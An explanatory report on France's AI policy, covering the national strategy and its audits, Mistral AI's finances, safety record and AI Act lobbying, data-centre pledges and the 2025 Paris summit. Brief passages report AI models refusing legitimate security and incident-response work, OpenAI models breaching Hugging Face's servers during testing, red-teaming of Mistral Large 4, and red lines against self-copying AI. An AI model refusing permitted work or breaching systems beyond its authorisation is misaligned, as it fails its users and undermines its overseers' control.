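# France's AI policy: the national strategy, Mistral, the Paris summit and INESIA

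## The national AI strategy since the 2018 Villani report

France has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence since March 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron launched "AI for Humanity". Its first phase, from 2018 to 2022, mainly funded research. A phase that began in 2023 aimed to spread AI through the economy, and Macron announced the current phase at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Throughout, the policy has aimed both to make France a leading AI power and to have public authorities test AI, regulate it and keep it under human control. These aims sometimes conflict.

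Several public bodies share responsibility for this policy. A national coordinator for AI steers it from the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, with a staff of little more than one deputy. Inria, the national research institute for digital science, coordinates research, and DINUM, the interministerial digital directorate, handles AI within the administration. The prime minister's investment secretariat signs the funding decisions, but the prime minister must also approve those above €15 million. This approval takes several months, according to the national audit court, the Cour des comptes, in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

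Much of the law on AI in France comes from the European Union, whose 2024 AI Act imposes duties that grow with a system's risk and apply in stages. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. AI sovereignty is the aim of running AI on models, chips and data centres that no foreign government or company can cut off.

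### The Villani report and the first phase

Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament, delivered *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence") in March 2018. He and his co-authors argued that France trained excellent researchers but lost too many of them to American companies, while American and Chinese platforms held the data. They proposed a network of interdisciplinary institutes, a supercomputer for AI research, better pay for young researchers and wider access to data. They also wanted to focus industrial effort on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. Macron's strategy took up research and training, open data, support for the sectors most exposed to AI, and ethics.

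It is hard to establish how much the state then spent. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gives a budget of €1.85 billion for the phase. The Cour des comptes found €1.527 billion programmed (set aside for a purpose) and €1.272 billion committed (formally promised), and reported that officials had the greatest difficulty reconstructing coherent accounts. Money also moved between purposes. Research funding rose from €445 million to €588 million, support for the economy fell from €390 million to €114 million, and a €128 million line for higher education below doctoral level fell to zero.

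The strategy's best-known result is the four "3IA" institutes (interdisciplinary institutes for artificial intelligence), which an international jury chose in April 2019. They were in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, and had 150 research chairs between them. Inria estimates that in four years they brought together more than 500 researchers, financed nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained over 13,000 people a year. The state also opened Jean Zay, a public supercomputer south of Paris that researchers can use for free if they publish their work. It started in 2019 with 16 petaflops of computing power, compared with 200 for the American supercomputer Summit, and reached 37 by 2022. Demand for computing time still exceeded supply after every extension.

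The auditors considered these real successes, along with France's stronger place in European research networks. Their 2023 evaluation had already concluded that the priority given to research kept France from falling behind. But the institutes only got going in 2021, the jury had passed over the large Université Paris-Saclay, and the drive to recruit researchers from abroad fell short. BigScience, a project that used Jean Zay, produced the language model Bloom, which performed similarly to GPT-3. Nobody turned it into anything like ChatGPT, which the auditors attribute to a lack of firm governance, too little money and the absence of a consortium of companies.

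### France 2030 and the AI clusters

In November 2021, the government announced an "acceleration phase" as part of France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan. The government promised €2.1 billion for this phase, €1.5 billion of it from the state. It had not evaluated the first phase beforehand and had not foreseen generative AI. The national AI research programme (€73 million, nine projects, more than 50 teams), which Inria leads with two other public research bodies, did not make generative AI a priority, even after a wide scientific consultation. Officials added a generative AI strand in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and budget pressure forced them to cut elsewhere that year.

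The largest item was the "AI clusters", the successors of the 3IA institutes. Nine university-led clusters share €360 million over five years, in amounts from €20 million to €75 million. The state had originally planned €450 million over seven years. Almost all the clusters found private co-financing far above the required 20%. The clusters should raise the number of people they train each year from about 39,000 in 2023 to more than 100,000 in 2030. It is less clear whether the teaching will last, because the grants mostly pay for temporary contracts and universities must find the permanent posts themselves.

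### The AI Commission of 2024

In September 2023 the government asked a commission of 15 experts for a new plan. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired it, and its members included Arthur Mensch, the head of the French model developer Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024) contains 25 recommendations at a cost of €27 billion over five years. That is roughly €5 billion a year, several times what the state had been spending through the strategy. The largest items, together with the two that concern oversight most directly, were these:

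| Recommendation | Cost over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|
| European semiconductor industry for AI | 7,700 |
| Digital and AI capacity of public services | 5,500 |
| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 |
| Health data and AI in care | 3,000 |
| Use of AI tools across the economy | 2,600 |
| AI in all higher education courses | 1,200 |
| Diplomacy for a global governance of AI | 300 |
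| Public and private capacity to evaluate AI systems | 15 |

The Commission also wanted a €10 billion "France & AI" fund of private and public money, a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France, and faster access to health data. It proposed a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their audit. Its members thought automation could add €250 to €420 billion to GDP after ten years, but that the boost would then end.

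The Commission addressed catastrophic risk under the heading "Should we be afraid of AI?" It answered no, and wrote that today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity. It argued that no existing system could surpass humans at every task, let alone endanger the species, and that policy cannot centre on prospects that may never materialise. It did call for vigilance, and therefore for a French capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The Commission relied on a RAND study to argue that generative AI did not seem to help with biological weapons more than an online search. In a later chapter, it accepted that machines would surpass humans "in many, many areas", but gradually and at an uncertain pace.

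The Commission's judgement about the models of early 2024 does not really address the concern of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, who were worried mainly about future systems. Its case therefore depends heavily on the word "gradually", for which it offered hardly any argument. It also described the extinction statement in the text but mistakenly cited the open letter that asked for a pause in AI development. The budget is harder to defend, because €15 million out of €27 billion, or about one euro in 1,800, is very little if vigilance through evaluation was the answer to these risks.

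Fourteen experts and five organisations published a counter-report.

### What the auditors found in 2025

By the time the Cour des comptes published its audit in November 2025, the acceleration phase was nearly over. The state's share of the money had shrunk at each step between the press release and the bank transfer:

| Step | € million | Share of the announcement | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
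| Announced, November 2021 | 1,500 | 100% | |
| Programmed for 2023-2025 | 1,055 | 70% | 70% |
| Committed by 30 June 2025 | 830 | 55% | 79% |
| Paid by 30 June 2025 | 289 | 19% | 35% |

The state had paid 35% of the money committed, 27% of the €1.1 billion programmed, and less than a fifth of the sum originally promised. The auditors put the 35% figure next to the €1.1 billion in their summary, so it is easy to misread as a share of that sum.

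The auditors attribute the low figure to late starts, and the clusters' timeline supports this. The government announced the clusters in November 2021, universities submitted their bids about a year later, and the state first committed money in November 2024. By June 2025 it had paid €61 million of the €360 million, which is not slow for five-year grants in their eighth month. Without the clusters, the paid share of committed money rises to just under half. The three years before anyone signed were therefore a bigger failure than the pace of payment, since three years is a long time in this field. The state was quick when it only had to buy equipment. It spent nearly all of the €40 million for extending Jean Zay, and the machine more than tripled in power, to 126 petaflops. Requests are still over five times what it can offer.

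The division of the money is perhaps the more serious finding. The phase's guiding aim was to spread AI through the economy, yet research and higher education received 65% of the programmed budget and adoption by companies received 1%. That 1% funded IA Booster, a €10 million advice scheme for small and mid-sized firms, for which the state had first planned €25 million. Some 700 firms had their data and possible uses of AI assessed, and about 120 went on to a plan for introducing a tool. The national coordinator's own office judged the results mixed. Officials had put so little into adoption because they expected money for promising French start-ups to spread AI more than consultancy for individual firms would. The auditors were not persuaded, and concluded that the expected acceleration had not taken place.

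They were more positive about France's international standing. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. It had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and several rankings placed it first in Europe for generative AI, ahead of the United Kingdom. I would not credit much of this to the strategy's second phase, because most of its money had not yet been paid out.

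Some totals given for French public spending on AI are larger, but not necessarily wrong. Including AI projects in all the other France 2030 programmes, from health to electronics, commitments had reached €3.4 billion by the end of 2024. French officials gave the OECD a figure of €4 billion for the whole plan.

One of the current phase's main aims is faster adoption of AI by companies. Macron announced the phase alongside pledges of €109 billion in private investment, mostly for data centres. Some earlier plans remain unfinished. They include €40 million for research chairs that was never committed during the previous phase, and Alice Recoque, a much larger public supercomputer due for completion by the end of 2026. The auditors asked the government to create a dedicated general secretariat for AI by the end of 2025 and to evaluate results properly before scaling up. They counted about a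 third of Villani's recommendations as still largely unimplemented.

### The state as a user of AI

Public services were a priority in 2018. The first phase committed €204 million to them and to public data. Part of this money funded 46 AI projects through a single call, including tools to detect fake online reviews and to remove names from court decisions. Most of these projects remained isolated experiments. From 2023 the strategy allocated nothing for this purpose, although the French Artificial Intelligence Commission soon afterwards proposed €5.5 billion for it.

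DINUM therefore worked cheaply and in-house, with open-source models. In 2023 it tested its best-known product, Albert, as a chat assistant for the staff of France Services, the local counters where residents get help with paperwork. The Cour des comptes reports critical weaknesses in the quality of the answers and in tracing them to their sources. Albert has lasted longer as an API, a shared service through which administrations send texts to open-source models for summarising, sorting, searching or transcription. More than 200 public digital products use it, making 10,000 requests a day. That is about 50 per product, which suggests that many use it lightly. The auditors found no objective evidence of its effect. They also thought that DINUM built too much itself when French software companies might have offered something better. The state has since become a customer of Mistral AI.

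Concerns about sovereignty have slowed the Health Data Hub, a platform meant to open the country's health records to medical research and AI. It started in 2020 on the cloud of a large American company. That year the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held that it could not entirely rule out access by American intelligence services. The government promised to move the platform to a European host within two years but did not. In the meantime it stopped asking for permission to copy the main health database, and the platform made slow progress. A tender for a sovereign host followed only in July 2025. The auditors complained that nobody had weighed the lost medical and economic benefits against the actual risk.

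In 2026 attention turned to the use of AI by ordinary civil servants. In April DINUM began to map the state's dependence on foreign technology, with AI software among the priorities. The state spends €4.2 billion a year on digital goods and services, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. The same month, three government inspectorates published their comparison of AI projects across the administration. In *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) drew attention to "shadow AI", the spontaneous use of AI tools by staff outside any official rules. Rather than only forbid this, their first proposal in the *Liste des propositions* (2026) was to give every public servant a secure general-purpose assistant, with rules of use set by the administration. They also wanted each administration to keep a map of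 its AI projects to avoid duplication.

In June 2026 the government went further, deciding to give civil servants a French AI assistant and bar them from using tools such as ChatGPT. The same month, DINUM published the *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), a common framework for how state employees should use AI at work. The guide has no regulatory force of its own, so it cannot be used to enforce the ban. Compliance will depend largely on whether the French assistant is good enough that staff have no reason to use other tools.

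## Mistral AI and the plan for data centres

French hopes for AI sovereignty rest largely on Mistral AI, which trains general-purpose models, sells them to firms and governments, and has begun to own the data centres they run on. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that their years in large American companies had convinced them an oligopoly was forming. They gave away their first models to break into the market, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

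### How Mistral makes money

Mistral has never made everything open. It did not release the weights of its first Large model (2024) or Medium 3 (2025). Its newest flagship, Large 4, has open weights, but any company offering the model as a service must buy a separate licence (Maier, *Le Chonk on the Scales*, 2026). Mistral does not publish its training data either. The European Open Source AI Index argued in April 2026 that Europe needs such data more than further open weights, and that Mistral crowds out smaller projects that are more open.

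Some customers use models that Mistral hosts and pay by the token, a unit of a few letters. Mensch gave the example of a model that costs €1 per million tokens read and €3 per million written. Others run the software on their own machines and pay for a licence and for the engineers who adapt it to their business. Clients include BNP Paribas, Stellantis, TotalEnergies and DINUM. About 30% of revenue comes from France and 75% from Europe as a whole. Mensch estimated that public bodies bring in 20% of software revenue, half of that from France.

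Early in 2026 Mensch put annualised revenue above $400 million. The company expects to pass €1 billion by the end of the year, but Mealha, in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*, describes this as annual recurring revenue. That is the current rate of sales projected over twelve months, so a fast-growing company will have booked less than that in 2026 itself. Research and development alone was to cost €1 billion this year. Mistral therefore still lives on its investors, who have provided about €5.8 billion in five rounds, a little of it as debt:

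| Round | Raised (€ million) | Valuation (€ million) | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 105 | about 240 | Lightspeed |
| December 2023 | 385 | almost 2,000 | Andreessen Horowitz |
| June 2024 | 600 | 5,800 | General Catalyst |
| September 2025 | 1,700 | 11,700 | ASML |
| September 2026 | 3,000 | over 21,000 | Samsung Electronics |

The latest round was the largest ever for a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Its other investors include an EU-backed fund, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and Nvidia.

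Much of the money will go into data centres. Mistral is spending €4 billion on them, with one site running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden, and it aims for a gigawatt of computing power by 2029. Mensch told the inquiry that owning data centres matters because electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of producing a token, so if Europe supplies only the power, nine tenths of the value goes elsewhere. He said a company that also runs the servers and models can keep a gross margin of around 50% and spend it on research.

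The one-gigawatt goal is very ambitious. Mensch estimated that building a gigawatt of capacity, including chips, costs $50 billion over five years, several times what Mistral has raised in total. The sites he listed were far smaller: clusters of 40 megawatts, 25 megawatts in Sweden, and 80 megawatts planned in France for 2027. Mistral would need very large loans to reach the goal, and lenders will want to see long contracts with customers first.

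### Large 4 and its rivals

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, three weeks after a public preview. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

Mistral Large 4 is the strongest open model from outside China, but overall it is well behind the best closed models and several Chinese open ones. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives it 26 points on its general index, which ranks it tenth of the 23 models compared, Maier reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the version of the index published two days before the release, according to *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) from Le Fil IA, an automated news digest. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) had found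 that the preview ranked behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek on the index's previous version.

In programming, Mistral has caught up with the Chinese developers. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 40% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Large 4 also ties with GLM-5.3 on a broader coding index, using 47% fewer tokens per task.

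The claims about cybersecurity are weaker. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Yet Large 4 scored 51% on the cyber index that Mistral published with the release, behind open models from DeepSeek (57%) and Xiaomi (56%). It got the highest score of any model on one component, reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it. Several leading closed models scored near zero on that component because they refused the task, so the result partly measures willingness to attempt it.

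Other French organisations work on different parts of AI. Kyutai is a non-profit laboratory in Paris, best known for its open speech models. The businessmen Xavier Niel, Rodolphe Saadé and Eric Schmidt funded it in 2023. H Company builds agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, and raised $220 million in 2024. LightOn sells generative AI that organisations run on their own servers, and has been listed on the Paris stock exchange since November 2024. Hugging Face, which three French founders started in New York, runs the main platform for sharing open models. Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop models that learn how the physical world behaves.

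### The fight over the AI Act in 2023

Mistral was seven months old when it became the centre of a dispute over European law. The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to impose binding duties on the developers of all foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI, where the risks arise, and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a description of each model and would at first face no penalties.

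Mensch made much the same argument in public. He thought the Act should return to its original purpose of product safety, because rules on models would burden newcomers more than the American incumbents. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022 and by then an adviser to Mistral and one of its founding shareholders, warned that the Act could kill the company. O also sat on the government's AI Commission with Mensch. Critics said O had a conflict of interest, which he denied. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of the Act, said that Mistral was defending its business and not the public interest.

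The effect of the lobbying is hard to judge, because Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect and the French government already wanted a national champion. But the three countries were large enough to threaten the whole law, which gave a very small company unusual influence.

The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though developers of open models are exempt from part of the documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply, which kept part of the French idea. Macron still complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. Two months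 later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a closed model. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard so much about an independent European champion with open models.

The Act presumes systemic risk when the training of a model takes more than 10^25 operations. The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to correct the model afterwards. Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, is a dense model, meaning it uses all 123 billion of its parameters on every token. Each token takes about 7.4 × 10^11 operations, so the model crosses the threshold after about 13.5 trillion tokens. Developers were already training on that much text in 2024.

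Only Large 4's 49 billion active parameters count, so its training would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens. The hardware gives another estimate. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts the training run at roughly two months, which on 3,800 chips is about 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds. The total passes 10^25 if each chip manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, around a fifth of its peak speed at ordinary training precision. Competent developers usually do better than that. Large 4 is therefore very probably above the threshold, in the same legal category as GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other American models that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists there. The exemption for open models does not apply above the threshold.

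### Mistral's position on safety

Mensch's case for open weights is mainly about power and dependence. Whoever controls a closed model can withdraw it, as happened in June 2026, when an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Stock argues that nobody can cut off a model once its weights are public. Mistral adds that defenders need models that will not refuse legitimate security work. In July, after OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing, Anthropic's models refused to help with much of the response, so the Hugging Face team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

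Mensch is dismissive of the dangers of advanced AI. He told the inquiry that an American competitor was very good at "marketing of fear", referring to Anthropic's Mythos and its ability to find software vulnerabilities. In his view, every developer's models are gaining such abilities steadily and predictably, and Mistral's own could find all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos. If that is right, it is a reason to test Mistral's models as strictly as Anthropic's. He said Mistral has a security and safety team, designs its products to keep people involved in important decisions, and gives customers tools to check what their applications do. Mistral also works with the French armed forces but claims no say over how they use its products, on the grounds that only the state has the democratic legitimacy to decide.

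One of Mistral's two formal commitments is to publish a safety framework, which describes the severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Mistral was one of 16 developers that made this promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and China’s Zhipu.ai among expanded signatories*. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American evaluation group, shows twelve companies with a published framework and puts Mistral among those that signed without publishing one. Mistral still had not published one in June 2026.

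In July 2025 Mistral also signed the EU code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. The same month, Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to write a safety framework and submit it to the European Commission, but does not always require them to publish it, so Mistral may well have an unpublished framework.

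The strongest criticism is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies. Mistral came last, with an F and a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The reviewers cited the missing framework, poor results on safety benchmarks and leadership that "consistently downplays" the risks of the most advanced models. Mistral answered that the index does not suit how it develops models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

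The company is partly right, because the institute campaigns on extreme risks and its index rewards disclosure heavily. Mistral did not return the survey, which probably lowered its score. But its answer does not explain why it has no published framework, since Meta and Nvidia have also released open models and both have published one. It also does not explain the benchmark results, which are consistent with an earlier outside test. In 2025 the security firm Enkrypt AI found that two Mistral models were at least 18 times as likely as leading closed models to give out dangerous chemical and biological information. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it had an interest in finding them.

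Mistral has done more since the index stopped collecting evidence in June. In August it released Shieldstral, a small open model that detects unsafe content. Before publishing the weights of Large 4, it let security companies and state authorities attack a version with fewer restrictions. It reports that the final model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. As Maier points out, though, anyone who has the weights can remove the training behind these refusals, and the figures do not measure how easily. Publishing the weights protects Mistral's customers from being cut off, but it also means that Mistral cannot withdraw a dangerous model. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, and Mistral allowed about three weeks for it.

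### The €109 billion

Macron presented the €109 billion pledged in February 2025 as France's answer to the American Stargate project. The figure is the total that investors said they would spend over several years. Almost none of it is French public money, although Bpifrance is a partner in the largest project. The money is not all private either, because the biggest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates, whose investment vehicle, MGX, is an Abu Dhabi state fund.

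Three pledges make up between 55% and 73% of the total:

| Investor | Pledge (€ billion) | Promised capacity | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, through MGX (Fouju, south-east of Paris) | 30-50 | 1.4 GW | First operations in 2028 |
| Brookfield, Canada (mainly data centres, with a large site near Cambrai) | 20 | Up to 1 GW at Cambrai | 2030 |
| Fluidstack, United Kingdom | 10 | 1 GW | First phase in 2026 |

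The remainder included €6 billion from Amazon and €3 billion from the French telecoms group Iliad.

At Mensch's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, even the upper end of the Emirati pledge would not pay for 1.4 gigawatts, and Fluidstack offered a gigawatt for about a fifth of that figure. The pledges can only match the capacities if they mostly pay for land, buildings and electrical equipment, and someone else buys the chips. Chips are the larger expense, and whoever pays for them will largely decide who uses the sites.

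The project involving Mistral is the Fouju campus, which the company presented with MGX, Bpifrance and Nvidia in May 2025. Construction was due to start in the second half of 2026. In May 2026 the public inquiry was under way and archaeologists were digging on the site. Mensch described Mistral's role as very minor, saying it holds a tiny stake and will rent some of the capacity, while another part will serve the "hyperscalers", the giant, mostly American cloud companies. He expected gigawatt sites to take until 2028 or 2029.

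Brookfield's pledge partly extends its existing business, since it owns Data4, a data-centre operator with a large campus south of Paris. Fluidstack's pledge was the least certain of the three, because the company was young and promised a huge site very quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic chose Fluidstack for a much bigger project, building $50 billion of data centres in the United States. Mensch testified in May 2026 that Mistral had the largest computing cluster in France. Mistral's clusters are usually about 40 megawatts, so none of the gigawatt projects can have had much running by then.

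In 2026 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, pledged a further €45-75 billion, equal to 41-69% of the 2025 total. If that money also had to cover chips, it would buy roughly one to two gigawatts of capacity at the price Mensch gave.

### Electricity, land and foreign control

France's main attraction for these investors is its power supply. About 70% of its electricity is nuclear, so it is low in carbon and available day and night, and the country produces some 90 terawatt-hours a year more than it uses. That surplus would cover the three large projects, which would consume about 30 terawatt-hours a year if their 3.4 gigawatts ran constantly. But Mensch expects demand from data centres in France to reach 40 gigawatts within five years or so, and he told the inquiry that the richest buyers would take the surplus within two years. The first of the next series of reactors is not due until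 2038.

Connecting a site to the grid is a more immediate problem. A very large connection can take five years or more, so the government promised faster procedures at 35 selected sites, and the grid operator, RTE, created a fast track that takes three to four years. Mensch also wants quicker permits and capacity reserved for European companies, but said that EU rules require neutral access to electricity. He blamed local authorities for leasing sites to whoever could pay. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that local authorities have little say, because investors and the state choose the locations.

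The data centres also face local opposition. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing member of parliament whose constituency includes Fouju, told Mensch that the campus there would use 100 hectares of farmland and as much power as the Flamanville nuclear plant, and doubted that much research would take place on the site. Campaigners in Marseille, where many undersea cables land, have joined digital rights groups in calling for a moratorium on large data centres. Mensch accepts that the sites damage the environment and compares them to mines, but argues that a country that suffers this damage should at least own the business.

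By that standard, the plan is a doubtful route to sovereignty. Most of the money is foreign, and American cloud companies will be among the main users. Mensch says that France has no pension funds able to invest on this scale, so the alternative is to build nothing. Even Mistral, in which venture capital firms hold less than 30%, depends on Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and partner at Fouju. Open weights protect Mistral's customers if Washington restricts access to American models, but not if it restricts the supply of chips.

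The presidential election of spring 2027 adds a political risk. Macron cannot stand again, and none of the gigawatt sites is likely to be complete before he leaves office. Nuclear power has broad support on the right and in the centre, so the election probably doesn't threaten the electricity supply. But the next president could change the priority data centres get for permits and grid connections, which is most of what the state contributes to the plan.

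## The Paris AI Action Summit, its critics and France's position on autonomous weapons

France was trying to shape international AI governance well before it courted investors in Paris. In 2020 it founded the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts, with Canada. The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was far larger and more political. It was the third in a series that the United Kingdom started at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, AI developers promised to produce safety frameworks by the Paris summit.

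### From safety to action

The Paris summit replaced the "Safety" in the name of Bletchley's "AI Safety Summit" with "Action", by which the organisers mostly meant getting people and companies to use AI. *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a deliberate turn from risk to optimism. France also brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its meeting at 100 people from 30 countries. The larger attendance made agreement harder to reach, but it suited Macron, who wanted to attract investment and announced the €109 billion of pledges at the summit.

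The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mainly under trust and took up much less of the agenda than it had at Bletchley. India co-chaired the summit, which gave the emphasis on poorer countries' access to AI more weight than France could have given it alone. The two countries also led the preparatory work on governance. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, reports that representatives of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups spent seven months mapping which parts of AI need governing.

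The best-funded result was Current AI, a foundation that funds open data, tools and models in the public interest. It started with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It has since appointed a chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, and become a working organisation. France also launched a coalition for sustainable AI with the UN's environment agency, UNEP, and its telecommunications agency. UNEP describes the coalition as a place for dialogue and joint projects, so members accept no limits on energy or water use. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory on AI's electricity use, as Climate Action reported, and opened it that April.

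### The declaration and the two refusals

The summit's final declaration is short and non-binding. Its signatories affirm that AI should be accessible, open, safe, trustworthy, sustainable and good for workers, and that a few companies should not dominate the market. They promise fewer actions: a platform for public-interest AI, which became Current AI; a network of observatories on jobs; and more work on energy. They also reaffirm their support for an independent UN scientific panel on AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that UN members agreed later in 2025 to establish the panel.

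The summit declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", so CSIS's view that safety had disappeared from the official documents is slightly too strong. The paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and says that signatories "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which is about the weakest support a government can give them. The only risks it promises to keep addressing are those to the integrity of information, and it adds a line on transparency. The declaration does not address biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

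Counts of the signatories differ because the list grew and people counted different things. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* also gave 60, "so far". CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs together. VOV World reported 61 countries, citing the Élysée, and Climate Action added the two unions to those 61 to reach 63. All these counts are much higher than Bletchley's 29 or Seoul's 11, and the signatories included China.

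The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly objected to its support for multilateral institutions and its language on inclusion, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and attacked European rules on online platforms and personal data. CSIS points out that Vance and Macron still largely agreed on putting opportunity and investment ahead of risk. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that its objection was indeed about national security rather than safety more broadly.

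### The critics and the organisers' case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to have the combined abilities of "a country of geniuses" by 2026 or 2027 and argued that governments were moving too slowly to keep up. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited computer scientist in the world, led the first International AI Safety Report, which had more than a hundred contributors and came out about a week before the summit. He discussed the report at many side events, several of them about loss of human control, while the leaders on the main stage talked about investment.

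Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had answered this kind of criticism in advance. She said the organisers did not want to spend their time talking only about risks when the opportunities were just as real. The organisers could also point to the number of countries taking part, since a discussion among the few states with advanced AI leaves out most of the world. They could also cite INESIA, the evaluation institute France had launched just before the summit.

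The Seoul promises came from companies, so reviewing them in Paris would not have required agreement among 60 governments. The point about numbers, though a good one, therefore does not explain why the promises were neglected. Many of the companies had published their frameworks on time, but none presented its framework at the summit, and several used the stage to show new products.

Some European officials were disappointed enough to consider asking for an end to the summits. The series continued, largely on the French model. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around "people, planet and progress". It was again a very large event with a trade fair, and it ended in a broad voluntary declaration, which this time both the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed. France has moved slightly back towards safety. It chairs the G7 in 2026, and one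 stated priority of the group's digital work is an international consensus on AI safety.

### The French safety community and its opponents

The French groups that worry about extreme risks are young and closely connected. Students from the écoles normales supérieures, a set of elite research universities, founded EffiSciences to steer young scientists towards pressing problems, including AI safety. ML4Good, which grew out of EffiSciences, now runs intensive courses of about ten days in several countries for people who can already program. CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, emerged from the same circle in 2024. Its staff study how well safeguards on language models work, write a textbook, teach at universities and advise policymakers. Pause IA, the French branch of an international protest movement, wants to halt the development of more powerful models until researchers know how to make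 them safe.

CeSIA's most visible project is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it organised with The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and a research centre at Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with support from more than 200 prominent people. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Candidates include AI control over nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. The reasoning is that such harms would cross borders and might be irreversible, so governments need to agree on limits before an accident. In the spring of 2026, CeSIA complained that international coordination on risk had made no significant progress since the Paris summit. The deadline for an agreement is now less than a month away.

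Yann LeCun, the best-known French sceptic, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival nonsense. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world and cannot really plan. The systems that might reach it do not exist yet, he says, and nobody can make a machine safe before knowing its design. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that rules on research would mostly protect the largest companies from open competitors.

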